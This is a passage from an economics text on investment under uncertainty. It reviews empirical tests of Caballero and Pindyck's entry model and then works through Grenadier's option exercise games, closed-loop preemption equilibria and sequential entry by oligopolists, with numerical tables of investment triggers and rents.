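They then put these volatilities into the entry rule. The required return was about 5 or 6 percentage points above the neoclassical cost of capital in the broad industries, ranging from 3.9 points in food and printing to 8.6 in primary metals. For the narrow industries they report about 12 points, although the premia they list average closer to 10. All these premia include 3.5 points that would remain without uncertainty, so uncertainty itself adds an average of a little under 2 points in the broad industries and almost 7 in the narrow ones. These are also predictions of the model, since nobody observed the returns that firms actually required.

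To get closer to actual behaviour, Caballero and Pindyck looked at how profitable capital was in each industry's best years. If entry puts a ceiling on profitability, an industry should be near that ceiling, which is the trigger for investment, when profits are highest. They used the best year, the average of the best three and the average of the best six, each relative to the industry's normal level, and compared these peaks with volatility across industries. For the broad industries, one more percentage point of volatility went with a trigger about 2% higher (a semi-elasticity of about 2). An increase in volatility from 10% to 20% would therefore raise a required return of 30% to about 36%. The entry rule gives almost the same semi-elasticity.

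The estimate for the narrow industries was about half as large. Caballero and Pindyck suggest that more of the volatility there is specific to individual firms and so has no effect on the trigger. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because a change in the demand for beer affects all brewers and, if new breweries can enter, should count as an industry-wide shock. If it doesn't count as one, the 12-point premium is too high, because its calculation treats all of the volatility as industry-wide.

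Caballero and Pindyck themselves point out a more serious problem, which is that a series with bigger jumps will usually reach higher peaks whether or not there is a ceiling. They write that they "do not purport these results as a test of the model" and call the numbers suggestive at best.

Janice Eberly showed how much this matters in another comment on Pindyck and Solimano, who had run the same kind of regression on data from 29 countries. She replaced the data with random numbers that had no ceiling and ran the regression 500 times. The coefficient on volatility averaged 4.1, or 3.7 when she used random numbers with more extreme values, compared with 3.5 in the real data. When Pindyck and Solimano instead measured the trigger by profitability in the years when a country's capital stock grew most, the effect of volatility was much smaller and no longer statistically significant. So these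 regressions provide hardly any evidence that the ceiling exists.

Hall also suggested that some of the measured volatility may be measurement error. Profit per unit of capital is what remains after paying for labour and materials, so a 1% error in the output price can cause an error of about 6% in profitability.

### Do firms respond to the two kinds of risk differently?

If a study found that only shared uncertainty delays investment, the way investors price risk could also explain the result. In standard finance theory, investors demand a higher return for risks that affect the whole economy, because they can't diversify them away, but not for the luck of a single company. Caballero and Pindyck acknowledge that this produces a similar pattern through a very different mechanism. A good test therefore has to distinguish among risks that affect the whole economy, one industry, and one firm.

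Such tests usually measure investment, while the theory is about triggers. Pindyck and Solimano warn that a higher trigger need not mean less capital in the long run. Firms in a volatile industry wait for higher returns, but they also spend more time with capital they no longer need. The theory does predict a temporary drop in investment after volatility rises, because projects that had almost reached the old trigger are further from the new one. In developing countries, Pindyck and Solimano found that a 5-percentage-point increase in volatility was accompanied by a fall in private investment of about 2% of GDP for several years. They found no such fall in richer countries.

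Bulan (2004), in *Real Options, Irreversible Investment and Firm Uncertainty*, measured the uncertainty of US manufacturing firms by the volatility of their daily stock returns. She split it into parts that follow the stock market and the firm's industry, and a remainder specific to the firm. Firms invested 6.4% less relative to their capital when industry uncertainty was one standard deviation higher, as Caballero and Pindyck's model would suggest, but 19.3% less when firm-specific uncertainty was one standard deviation higher.

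The second result contradicts the simple model, in which this effect should be zero. Scrap value and temporary shutdown can't explain it, since they would make firms invest sooner. The most likely explanation is that many manufacturers, unlike an anonymous entrant, have protected opportunities that they can learn about before investing. Every source of uncertainty then gives them a reason to wait, as it does for a lone firm. Another possible explanation is that managers dislike risk, but Bulan argues against this because the effect of uncertainty varies with how much competition a firm faces.

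Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009), in *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition*, studied 1,214 individual condominium projects built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. When the volatility of neighbourhood prices was one standard deviation higher, the chance that a developer would start building in a given month was 13% lower, about the same effect as a 9% fall in prices. They call part of this risk "idiosyncratic" because it is unrelated to the stock market. But all developers in a neighbourhood face the same local prices, so in Caballero and Pindyck's terms it is industry-wide uncertainty, which their model predicts will delay investment.

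The effect of competition is harder to reconcile with the model. With an average number of rival projects nearby, the reduction was 13%, but with 50% more rivals it was only 9%. For the 5% of projects with the most potential competitors, the idiosyncratic part of volatility had almost no effect on timing. In Caballero and Pindyck's model, shared uncertainty delays investment even though the number of competitors is practically unlimited. Project size may explain the difference. An apartment building is a large investment on a particular site, and a developer who waits can lose buyers to the building next door. Someone who waits to plant a coffee tree doesn't face that risk, because one more tree elsewhere doesn't affect the price.

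## How fast does the reward for waiting shrink as firms are added?

Unlike a coffee planter, a company that owns a third of its industry has to consider how one more unit will affect the income from its existing ones. Grenadier (2002) presents the best-known model of such industries in *Option Exercise Games* and finds that competition "drastically erodes" the value of the option to wait.

His industry has n identical firms that make the same product. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues describe how it works. Any firm can add capacity at any time, in steps as small as it likes, at a sunk cost of I per unit. All firms produce at full capacity and sell at the price that clears the market. In the version with constant demand elasticity, that price is

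P = X Q^(−1/γ),

where Q is the industry's total capacity and X is the state of demand, which follows geometric Brownian motion. While nobody builds, the price moves in proportion to X and has the same trend μ and volatility σ.

Each firm plans its capacity for every path demand might take, taking the other firms' plans as given. Such a plan is an open-loop strategy because it responds to demand but not to what rivals actually build. Back and Paulsen (2009) showed in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games* that the results depend on this assumption.

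### The trigger for n firms

Suppose the industry has 100 units of capacity and the demand elasticity is 1.5. One more unit adds 1% to capacity and lowers the price by about two-thirds of a percent. A monopolist owns all 100 existing units, so the lower price costs it about two-thirds of one unit's revenue. The new unit therefore adds only about a third of its own revenue to the firm's total.

If two firms own 50 units each and one of them builds another, it loses only a third of the new unit's revenue on its existing capacity. Its rival loses the same amount, but the builder has no reason to count that loss. The builder's total revenue therefore rises by two-thirds of what the new unit earns. With ten firms, it rises by 93% of what the new unit earns.

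In general, a firm with a market share of 1/n has a marginal revenue of

P × (1 − 1/(nγ)).

The factor in brackets is constant, so marginal revenue has the same trend and volatility as the price. The firm's decision about its next unit is then the same as in Leahy's competitive industry, with marginal revenue in place of the price. It builds when marginal revenue reaches the competitive trigger p*. Writing pₙ for the price at that moment,

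pₙ = nγ/(nγ − 1) × p*.

In the example with round numbers, p* is 0.08I. Two firms facing an elasticity of 1.5 wait for a price of 0.12I, and a monopolist waits for 0.24I.

Steg (2009) reached the same formula by extending his argument for perfect competition, using marginal revenue in place of revenue, and noted that it agrees with Grenadier's results. His solution also covers demand that sometimes jumps upwards, which changes the competitive trigger but not the factor nγ/(nγ − 1). Novy-Marx found the same factor for two firms whose capital wears out.

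In Grenadier's model, new capacity can also take several years to build. Firms then look at the price they expect on completion, counting all capacity already under construction. With a two-year delay and a 4% discount rate, that expected price has to be about 8% higher than the trigger price without a delay, regardless of the number of firms, because each firm must also recover two years of interest.

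### The profit on each unit

At the price ceiling, a unit's value is proportional to the ceiling. Since it is worth I when the ceiling is p*, it is worth I × pₙ/p* with n firms. Subtracting the cost gives the rent at exercise:

pₙ/p* − 1 = 1/(nγ − 1).

With two firms and an elasticity of 1.5, every new unit is worth 1.5I, a rent of 50%. The firms still don't build more, because one more unit would also reduce the value of the builder's other units by 0.5I, cancelling the rent.

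The table shows how the trigger and the rent change with the number of firms, for an elasticity of 1.5 and the round-number example. The last column compares the industry's capacity with that of a perfectly competitive industry facing the same demand, if both started with no capacity.

| Number of firms | Trigger as a multiple of p* | Trigger as a multiple of the break-even price | Rent at exercise | Capacity, % of competitive level |
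|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 200% | 19 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 50% | 54 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 2.57 | 29% | 69 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 15% | 81 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 2.14 | 7% | 90 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0% | 100 |

Adding a second firm cuts the rent by three quarters, by far the largest effect of any added firm. After that, each doubling of the number of firms cuts it by somewhat more than half.

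The industry's total profit falls more slowly, because more firms also sell more units. Starting from nothing, two firms together earn about 71% of what a monopolist would earn, three firms 51%, and ten firms 17%. The ten firms share that 17%, so each gets less than 2% of the monopolist's profit.

The rent also determines the value of a firm's right to expand later. When the price is at the trigger, the discounted cost of all future expansion is γ/(β − γ) times the cost of today's capacity, or three times in this example. The firm earns its rent on every dollar of that cost. Measured by profit, the reward for waiting therefore does shrink drastically as firms are added. A monopolist's right to expand is worth 6I for each unit it already has, twice the value of the unit itself. The right is worth 1.5I per unit to a firm in a duopoly and only about 0.21I to one of ten firms.

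The trigger price falls much less than the reward for waiting. Ten firms still wait until the price is more than twice the break-even price, and adding more firms never brings that multiple below 2.

### What "near zero net present value" means

Grenadier writes that competition leads firms to invest "at very near the zero net present value threshold". This threshold is p* rather than the break-even price, because the net present value takes later investment into account. With ten firms, the trigger is 0.086I, which is close to p*.

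Kijima and Shibata (2005), in *Real Options in an Oligopoly Market*, confuse the two thresholds. They say Grenadier claimed that the trigger converges to the "traditional NPV criterion" as the number of firms grows without limit. They define this criterion as the break-even price and say that, in such a competitive market, there is no need to wait once the payoff is marginally positive. If firms held the price down to 0.04I, each new unit would be worth only half its cost.

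Kijima and Shibata then show that in their own model, where each firm invests once, the trigger stays above the break-even level even with infinitely many firms. They present this as a contrast with Grenadier's result, but the trigger also stays above break-even in his model.

Grenadier's earlier, less technical article, *Option Exercise Games* (2000), may have added to the confusion. It gives the example of a property developer who, under standard option models, should wait until building would be very profitable. In practice, competition and the fear of preemption are likely to force developers to build much earlier. The 2002 model supports this conclusion if "much earlier" means earlier than a monopolist would build, since the monopolist's trigger in the example is three times the competitive one.

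Competition lowers the trigger in Grenadier's model only because each firm owns a smaller part of the capacity that loses value when the price falls. As Steg pointed out in 2024, firms with open-loop strategies don't need to worry about preemption. A firm that builds early can't discourage its rivals, because they will carry out their plans anyway.

### Uncertainty and market power

Writing out p* separates the reasons for delay:

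pₙ = (r − μ)I × β/(β − 1) × nγ/(nγ − 1).

The uncertainty multiple, β/(β − 1), depends on the discount rate and how demand moves, but not on the number of firms. The last factor, which measures market power, depends on the number of firms and the elasticity of demand, and volatility doesn't affect it. In this model, adding firms therefore removes only the part of the delay that comes from market power.

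The following table shows both effects in the round-number example. The middle column gives the prices at which firms would expand if they could sell capacity back at full cost at any time. According to Steg's 2009 paper, such firms choose capacity so that marginal revenue equals the interest on a unit's cost, here 0.04I.

| Industry | Investment fully reversible | Investment irreversible and demand uncertain |
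|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition | 0.04I | 0.08I |
| Two firms | 0.06I | 0.12I |
| Monopoly | 0.12I | 0.24I |

Uncertainty combined with irreversibility doubles the price in every row. Market power raises the price by 50% in a duopoly and 200% in a monopoly, whether or not the investment is reversible. Because the two effects multiply, market power adds more to the price when demand is uncertain (0.16I instead of 0.08I for a monopolist).

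The rent at exercise doesn't depend on volatility. If volatility rose from 20% to 30%, all the triggers in the right-hand column would rise by almost 40%, but firms in a duopoly would still earn 50% on each new unit, as they would if demand were constant. The lone firm with a single protected project, by contrast, earns a rent of 100% at a volatility of 20% and nothing when the price is constant, so its rent is a reward for waiting under uncertainty.

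Grenadier's firms may therefore be losing ordinary oligopoly profits, rather than an option value, as their number grows. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues report that Novy-Marx later took this view, calling these option values merely above-normal rents from oligopolistic competition. This seems right for the profit on each unit, but volatility still affects the total value of a firm's right to expand, because it makes large booms more likely and firms add more capacity in a boom.

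In *An Equilibrium Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, an early draft of the work in which he made that criticism, Novy-Marx (2003) also argues that the delay under perfect competition is "not a real options effect", since the option premium is zero. This is mostly a question of terminology, because the industry still delays investment.

### What the delay looks like

A monopoly and a competitive industry may well add capacity at the same times. In Steg's solution, firms that start with no capacity add some whenever demand reaches a new high, regardless of how many firms there are. The monopolist adds less each time, so at an elasticity of 1.5 it always has 19% of the competitive capacity. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues report that firms in an oligopoly also expand at the same times as a monopolist would in Aguerrevere's 2003 model, where firms can leave capacity idle.

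A monopolist needs X to be three times as high as a competitive industry does before it builds the hundredth unit, for example. If X grew at a steady 2% a year, the monopolist would build that unit about 55 years later than the competitive industry. The delay would be 20 years with two firms and between three and four years with ten.

When X has no trend, some of this capacity never gets built. If the price starts at 0.04I in an industry with existing capacity, the chance that it ever rises enough for a monopolist to expand is about 17%. The chance is about 33% with two firms, 47% with ten, and still only 50% under perfect competition.

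### How demand elasticity changes the speed

The number of firms and the elasticity enter the formulas only through their product, nγ, so doubling the elasticity has the same effect on the rent as doubling the number of firms. Even a monopolist has little reason to hold back if buyers can easily switch to something else, because extra output then hardly lowers the price. Several firms can still earn large rents if buyers have no good alternative.

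| Number of firms | Rent, elasticity 0.6 | Rent, elasticity 1.0 | Rent, elasticity 1.5 | Rent, elasticity 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No investment | No investment | 200% | 111% |
| 2 | 500% | 100% | 50% | 36% |
| 3 | 125% | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| 5 | 50% | 25% | 15% | 12% |
| 10 | 20% | 11% | 7% | 6% |

The rent falls to 50% with two firms when the elasticity is 1.5, but only with five when it is 0.6. Getting the rent below 10% takes 19 firms at an elasticity of 0.6, eight at 1.5, and six at 1.9. The number of firms is therefore a poor guide to the rent unless one also knows how buyers respond to the price.

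In the two entries without investment, expansion can't raise the firm's revenue. If the elasticity is 0.6, a monopolist that adds 1% to its capacity lowers the price by about 1.7%, so its revenue falls. It won't expand no matter how strong demand becomes. The formulas therefore require an elasticity above 1/n, a condition that Grenadier also imposes, according to Steg.

The elasticity must also be smaller than β, which is 2 in the example. Otherwise the value of the firms becomes infinite, because when demand is very elastic, a boom leads to so much new capacity that discounting can't keep the total finite.

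Constant elasticity is also a convenient assumption that may not hold as an industry grows. Grenadier solved his model for a straight-line demand curve too, where each extra unit lowers the price by a fixed amount b. A firm that adds a unit therefore loses b on each of the Q/n units it already owns. If demand shifts by random dollar amounts instead of percentages, the trigger exceeds the competitive one by bQ/n. Doubling the number of firms halves this gap, but if demand growth also doubles total capacity, the gap is unchanged.

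### Why a firm can still ignore later investment

A firm in Grenadier's industry can work out its trigger by assuming that no firm, including itself, will build again after its next unit. Such a myopic firm still accounts for its market power, since it knows that the next unit will lower the price of its existing units.

When the price is 0.12I, a duopoly firm's marginal revenue is 0.08I, so it makes the same two mistakes as a myopic firm in a competitive industry at a price of 0.08I. It overestimates the gain from building now and the gain from waiting, each by I, and the mistakes cancel as long as rivals stick to their plans.

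Unlike a small competitive firm, this firm will also build later units itself. It can ignore them when it decides on the current unit, because it can count each later unit's effect on earlier ones when it decides on that unit. It can therefore treat every unit as a separate project with its own best date.

The myopic firm's timing was also best for society in perfect competition, but it isn't in a duopoly. A firm in a duopoly counts the lower price on its existing units as a loss, while a planner counts it as a transfer to the buyers of those units. So the planner would build at 0.08I, but the two firms wait for 0.12I.

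The same reasoning applies when firms start with different amounts of capacity. A firm with market share s has a trigger of p*/(1 − s/γ), so larger firms wait for higher prices. Suppose the elasticity is 1.5 and one firm owns two-thirds of a duopoly's capacity. The smaller firm starts building at 0.103I, while the larger one would wait for 0.144I. As the smaller firm grows, its trigger rises, and both firms have a trigger of 0.12I once it has caught up. Steg proved in 2009 that the larger firm builds nothing until then, so a head start in capacity doesn't last if demand grows enough.

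This catching up depends on every firm being able to add a unit on the same terms. Novy-Marx argues that the reward for waiting erodes rapidly in Grenadier's model because firms can expand in arbitrarily small steps at a constant cost per unit. The owner of an empty city lot can put up an office tower without giving anything up, but the owner next door may first have to demolish a fifteen-storey apartment building. The two owners are not really competing for the same opportunity, even if the city has thousands of landlords.

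Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues consider the assumption of fixed plans a good approximation for large oligopolies, where one firm's decisions hardly affect what the others do. The assumption is harder to accept with two or three firms, because each has good reason to watch what the others build, and these are the cases in which the formula gives the largest rents.

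## Does the result hold when firms can react to one another?

In Grenadier's duopoly, each firm waits to invest until the price reaches 0.12I because it expects its rival to follow a fixed plan. If firms can see and respond to what their rival builds, they may no longer wait. Back and Paulsen showed that Grenadier's triggers form an equilibrium only when firms use fixed plans, called open-loop strategies. With closed-loop strategies, which depend on rivals' actual capital as well as on demand, a firm can invest a little sooner and take growth that would have gone to its rivals.

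### A plan that a firm would not keep

Suppose firms A and B own 50 units each, the demand elasticity is 1.5, and the price is 0.12I. A then unexpectedly builds another 100 units, which lowers the price to about 0.076I. B's open-loop plan depends only on demand, so B still adds capacity the next time demand reaches a new high. B would do better to wait, because the price is below even the competitive trigger of 0.08I. If B can change its plan, A has no reason to believe B will stick to it.

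Game theorists therefore usually look for equilibria that are subgame perfect, meaning that each firm's strategy is still its best choice after any sequence of moves, including moves that nobody expected. Grenadier's equilibrium is not subgame perfect. Chevalier-Roignant and Trigeorgis (2011), in *Preemptive Capacity Investment under Uncertainty*, trace the problem to each firm's belief that its rivals' capital always grows in step with its own and that they can't depart from this path. They point out that Grenadier assumes this belief rather than deriving it.

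According to Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues, fixed plans are the more realistic assumption when firms learn of their rivals' moves only after very long delays, or when they have committed to a path of investment. In most other cases, firms can observe their rivals' moves and react.

### How undercutting removes the profit

In the earlier example, when A and B own 50 units each and the price is 0.12I, each firm is worth 150I under fixed plans, half from its existing units and half from its right to expand. Neither builds another unit, because the loss on its other units would cancel the 0.5I profit on the new one.

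Now suppose that B follows a simple rule and builds whenever the price reaches 0.12I. A can build just before that, at 0.1199I, so the price never reaches 0.12I and B never builds. A's new units replace the ones B would have built, which leaves the price almost the same as it would have been anyway. A's existing units therefore lose no more than they would have lost to B's investment. This removes the cost that held A back, and A makes a profit of almost 0.5I on every new unit, including those B would have built.

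B can do the same to A by building at 0.1198I, and so on. The table uses formulas from Steg's 2024 paper to show the value of a firm with 50 units, in multiples of I, when the price reaches each trigger.

| Trigger | Firms share the growth equally | Firm takes all the growth | Firm leaves all the growth to its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12I | 150 | 225 | 75 |
| 0.10I | 100 | 137.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.09I | 75 | 93.75 | 56.25 |
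| 0.08I | 50 | 50 | 50 |

At every trigger price above 0.08I, a firm gains by adding the capacity its rival would have added. At 0.08I, a new unit is worth exactly what it costs, so neither firm cares who builds it. The trigger price doesn't fall further, because new units would then lose money and each firm would leave the other to build them.

Two firms are therefore enough to produce the perfectly competitive outcome. Steg proved that p* is the only constant price trigger that can be an equilibrium when both firms can react. The equilibrium determines how much capacity the industry has but not who owns it, so one firm may build everything and the other nothing.

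The rows of the table are for different levels of demand, which makes the firms' loss look larger than it is. At a price of 0.08I, each firm would be worth 100I if both could commit to a trigger of 0.12I. Undercutting reduces this to 50I, the cost of replacing the firm's capacity.

Back and Paulsen write that in the competitive equilibrium, the option to delay has zero value and all firms follow the simple net-present-value rule. As in Grenadier's article, this net present value accounts for later investment, so firms still wait until the price reaches 0.08I.

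### Triggers that depend on market share

B is easy to exploit in this example because its trigger stays at 0.12I no matter how much A builds. Novy-Marx studied firms whose triggers depend on their market shares and found that such firms can keep the Cournot profit.

The obvious candidate is the Cournot trigger for a firm's current share, p*/(1 − s/γ). If A builds more than its half, B's share falls, and so does B's trigger. Suppose A adds one unit when each firm has 50. The price falls by about 0.67%, but B's trigger falls by only about 0.50%, so B builds about a seventh of a unit less than it otherwise would, according to Novy-Marx's formula. The extra unit raises A's value by 1.07I. A therefore still has a reason to preempt, but its profit from doing so is 7% of the sunk cost, compared with 50% when B's trigger doesn't change.

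The result changes when buyers respond weakly to the price. With an elasticity of 0.6, A's extra unit lowers the price by about 1.7% but lowers B's trigger by about 5%, so B builds half a unit more and A loses money. For elasticities between 0.5 and 1, the ordinary Cournot triggers are therefore an equilibrium even if firms can react.

For higher elasticities, B has to react a little more strongly, and Novy-Marx calculates how far it must lower its trigger to make preemption unprofitable for A, the larger firm. If A's share rises to 55%, B would build at about 0.1143I under the ordinary Cournot rule, and lowering this to about 0.1134I is enough. Novy-Marx calls this "preempting preemption". B can do this because a smaller firm always loses less from a lower price than a larger one.

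Since neither firm gains by building early, each keeps half the market and builds at a price of 0.12I. Every new unit earns the same 50% rent as in Grenadier's model, and the rent doesn't shrink as the industry grows, because the triggers depend on the firms' market shares, not their size. The price at which the firms actually build is constant, but it would fall if one of them got ahead, so this result doesn't contradict Steg's proof about constant triggers.

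The same method also produces equilibria with lower profits, down to the competitive outcome at 0.08I. Both firms are best off in the Cournot equilibrium, which is a reason to expect them to settle on it if they use strategies of this kind. Novy-Marx takes no position on whether firms will use such strategies.

These equilibria also suggest that, contrary to an older idea, building first lets a firm keep a larger share of a market only if demand never changes and capital lasts forever. In that case, with an elasticity of 1.5, the first mover ends up with about 56% of the capacity, because there is nothing left to compete for once both firms have built. When demand fluctuates or capital wears out, new opportunities keep appearing and the smaller firm can take them, so the leader's extra capacity brings no lasting advantage. Novy-Marx does not rule out that moving first can help for other reasons,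 such as a product becoming more useful as more people use it.

### Two firms that behave like a monopolist

Firms can even do better than in Cournot competition. In another of Novy-Marx's equilibria, two firms of equal size wait for the monopolist's trigger, which is 0.24I in the example. If one builds a unit earlier, the other immediately builds one too, so each firm knows that adding one unit will bring two onto the market. Because each firm owns half the existing capacity, it loses as much from two extra units as a monopolist would from one, so neither wants to build before a monopolist would.

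This equilibrium requires an elasticity above 1 and demand that doesn't grow too slowly, and the example satisfies both conditions. It also requires firms to measure each other's capacity perfectly. If A's estimate of B's capacity is slightly too high, A thinks it has fallen behind and builds. B sees this and responds, and the firms quickly bring the price down to 0.12I. Novy-Marx shows that any measurement error, however small, breaks the equilibrium. The strategies that support the Cournot outcome don't have this weakness.

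### Triggers that fall as firms grow

Steg found a different way out of what he calls the "preemption trap". In his equilibria, both firms build when the price reaches

p* + c/(capital of the larger firm),

where c is a constant that is the same for both. If c is zero, this is the competitive trigger. If c is positive, new units earn a profit, but any firm that gets ahead lowers the price at which both firms will build in future.

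The size of c is limited. When the firms have the same capital, neither can have a trigger above its own Cournot trigger, because it would then want to build even if its rival never did. Steg's condition is that each firm must start with capital of at least c(2γ − 1)/p*. If both start with q₀ units, the largest possible c is therefore

c = p*q₀/(2γ − 1).

At the start, the trigger is then

p* + p*/(2γ − 1) = 2γ/(2γ − 1) × p*,

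which is exactly the Cournot trigger for two firms. In the example, with 50 units each, c is at most 2I and the trigger starts at 0.08I + 2I/50 = 0.12I.

The trigger then falls as the firms grow, unlike in Novy-Marx's Cournot equilibrium. The table shows the most profitable of Steg's equilibria, with rents calculated from his triggers.

| Capacity of each firm | Trigger | Rent at exercise |
|---|---|---|
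| 50 | 0.120I | 23% |
| 100 | 0.100I | 13% |
| 200 | 0.090I | 7% |
| 500 | 0.084I | 3% |

The rent in the first row is less than half the Cournot rent of 50%, although the trigger is the same. A unit built at 0.12I faces lower and lower price ceilings, so it is worth 1.23I instead of 1.5I. A 32% increase in demand is enough for the firms to double their capacity, and by then the rent has fallen to 13%.

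The value of a firm shows why preemption doesn't pay. When the price is at the trigger and a firm is at least as large as its rival, Steg's formula for its value simplifies to I times the sum of its capital and c/p*. With c at its maximum in the example, a firm with 50 units is worth 75I. Building one more unit ahead of its rival costs I and raises the firm's value by only I, to 76I. The new unit is profitable in itself, but it lowers the trigger from 0.12I to about 0.119I, which makes the firm's other capacity less valuable. The firm's value therefore exceeds the cost of its capital by 25I however large it becomes, so the excess per unit falls as the firm grows.

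If the firms start with different amounts of capital, the smaller one builds alone until it has caught up. The smaller firm's initial capital limits c, and the larger firm's capital determines the trigger. With 50 and 100 units, for example, the highest possible trigger is 0.10I, and it stays there until the firms are equal. If one firm starts with no capital, c must be zero. Equilibria of this type therefore can't protect an established firm's profits from a newcomer that can expand on the same terms.

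### Why reactions are hard to model

Steg's article came more than 20 years after Grenadier's, partly because a reaction is difficult to define in continuous time. If firms decided once a month, firm B could see what firm A built in March and respond in April, but in continuous time there is no next moment at which to respond.

One difficulty is that, as in the planner's problem, optimal investment has no well-defined rate, so a strategy can't set how fast a firm builds in response to how fast its rival builds. It has to be defined in terms of amounts of capital instead. But capital can't shrink when demand does, so a firm's capital can't depend only on current demand and the rival's current capital. Steg lets demand and the rival's capital determine a minimum for the firm's capital. Whenever this minimum rises above the firm's actual capital, the firm builds just enough to reach it.

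Another difficulty is that the same pair of strategies can lead to many different outcomes. If both firms build whenever the price reaches 0.12I, A might do all the building, or B might, or they might share it in any proportion. In each case the price stays at or below 0.12I and both firms have followed their strategies. Steg therefore requires an equilibrium to have an outcome that is best for each firm among those compatible with its rival's strategy. A trigger of 0.12I fails this requirement because each firm would prefer to do all the building itself.

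Novy-Marx instead starts with short decision periods and makes them shorter and shorter. He assumes that when both firms want to build, the smaller one builds so much faster that it does all the building. Chevalier-Roignant and Trigeorgis treat investment as if it had a rate, which they admit is not rigorous. They find that a firm should invest until the value of another unit equals its cost, as in standard investment theory, provided the value includes the rival's reaction. They could not solve for the firms' values explicitly.

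### What the number of firms leaves open

Firms' values differ greatly across the equilibria. The table compares the equilibria for two firms with 50 units each, at the demand level where the price is 0.12I. The last column shows each firm's value minus its spending on new capacity.

| Equilibrium | Trigger | Rent at exercise | Value of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 0.08I | 0% | 50I |
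| Steg's, with the largest c | 0.12I, falling towards 0.08I | 23%, falling towards 0% | 75I |
| Cournot | 0.12I | 50% | 150I |
| Shared monopoly | 0.24I | 200% | 187.5I |

Firms don't build below 0.08I in any of these equilibria. The ability to react therefore doesn't eliminate the delay caused by uncertainty, and in some equilibria it adds to the delay. How much profit firms earn by waiting is much less certain.

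Theory gives only weak reasons to choose among these outcomes. Steg considers the competitive outcome "much less reasonable" than his equilibria with positive profits, because its firms build only out of indifference and gain nothing by preempting each other. By the same argument, the Cournot outcome is more reasonable than Steg's equilibria, since both firms earn more in it. But firms that can coordinate on the best equilibrium might also try to share a monopoly, and whether they succeed depends on how well they can observe each other.

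The choice between open-loop and closed-loop equilibria matters less when there are many firms. Fudenberg and Levine (2008) start from the idea that nobody has much reason to react when one small player changes its behaviour, so the two kinds of equilibrium should be almost the same. In *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Equilibria in Dynamic Games with Many Players*, they examine when this is true. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues cite this work as showing that the two converge as the number of players grows, and they base their case for fixed plans in large oligopolies on it.

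The example fits this argument. With ten firms, the rent is 7% in the Cournot equilibrium and zero in the competitive one, so it matters little which of the two applies. A shared monopoly would still be far more profitable, but all ten firms would have to notice and match every unit any of them built. With two firms, the rent can be anything from zero to 200%, depending on what each firm can observe and how it expects the other to respond.

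## What changes when each firm makes one large investment?

In the models of Grenadier, Novy-Marx and Steg, firms can expand in steps as small as they like. A firm that has to build a whole factory before it can sell anything can't do this. If it enters a new market first, it has the market to itself until a rival builds a factory too, and then its profit drops at once. In a 2006 working paper, published in 2009, Bouis and colleagues worked out when such firms enter.

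In the model, n identical firms can each invest once, at a sunk cost of I, and none is active at the start. When k firms are active, each earns Y × Dₖ a year. Y is the size of the market, which follows geometric Brownian motion, and Dₖ falls with each entrant. The triggers for investment are therefore market sizes instead of prices.

Their main numerical case has a sunk cost of 10, a discount rate of 10% and a demand elasticity of 1.25. Active firms are Cournot competitors and can change their output at any time. Profit per firm (Dₖ) is 0.535 with one active firm, 0.176 with two and 0.082 with three. The market grows by an average of 3.3% a year with a volatility of 12.5%, which makes β about 2.32 and the uncertainty multiple about 1.76. A firm that expected to remain the only one forever would break even at a market size of (r − μ)I/D₁, or about 1.26.

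### Working back from the last entrant

Once all the others have entered, the last firm has no rival to fear. It faces the lone firm's problem with a profit of Dₙ, so its trigger is

Yₙ = β/(β − 1) × (r − μ)I/Dₙ.

With two firms, the second enters at a market size of 6.71. If both firms followed fixed plans, the first would enter at 2.21, the same trigger as for a lone firm. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues show that, under such plans, early entrants do better than later ones. In the numerical case, the first firm's investment would have a net present value of 4.86 when it enters, while the other firm's right to enter later would be worth only 0.58.

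If firms can react, the second firm won't accept this. As with small steps, each firm tries to invest just before the other, until being first is worth no more than being second. This happens at a market size of 1.40, where both positions are worth 0.20.

The same reasoning gives every earlier trigger. The firm in position k must be indifferent between entering now and taking the next position:

YₖDₖ/(r − μ) − I = (Yₖ/Yₖ₊₁)^β × [Yₖ₊₁Dₖ/(r − μ) − I]

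Both sides use the same profit, Dₖ, because everything after the next entry affects the firm equally in either position. The positions differ only in the profit the firm earns before that entry and the date on which it pays I. For the first of two firms, the profits from its time alone are worth 9.74 at a market size of 1.40. Postponing the payment of 10 until the market reaches 6.71 would save the same amount, because that payment is worth only 0.26 today.

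### From one firm to ten

The table shows when the first firm enters and what it gains by entering. The rents and the multiples of the break-even level follow from the figures in the paper.

| Number of firms | First entrant's trigger | Multiple of break-even | Net present value at entry | Rent at exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.21 | 1.76 | 7.58 | 76% |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.11 | 0.20 | 2% |
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.20 | 0.041 | 0.4% |
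| 4 | 1.47 | 1.17 | 0.011 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.48 | 1.18 | 0.0002 | 0.002% |

The second firm removes almost all of the first entrant's rent. Part of the drop from 7.58 to 0.20 occurs because the two figures are for different market sizes. At a market size of 1.40, the lone firm's opportunity is worth 2.63, so a second firm reduces the value of an opportunity by 92% rather than 97%.

Competition also shortens the delay before the first firm enters, but doesn't eliminate it. If the market grew at a steady 3.3% a year, a lone firm would enter about 17 years after the market reached the break-even level. The first of two firms would enter after about three years, the first of three after almost six, and the first of ten after about five.

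Bouis and colleagues see the falling values as confirming Grenadier's result. But the trigger settles at about 18% above break-even and hardly changes once there are more than four firms.

### Why a third firm delays the first

A third competitor makes the first entry later than it would be with two. The triggers of the other entrants show why.

| Number of firms | First entrant | Second entrant | Third entrant | Fourth entrant |
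|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.71 | – | – |
| 3 | 1.51 | 4.55 | 14.36 | – |
| 4 | 1.47 | 5.06 | 10.34 | 24.98 |

In a market with only two firms, the second can wait as long as it likes to enter. With a third firm, the second could lose its place by waiting, so it enters at 4.55 instead of 6.71. The first firm then has less time alone in the market, which was its reward for entering early, so it waits longer, until 1.51.

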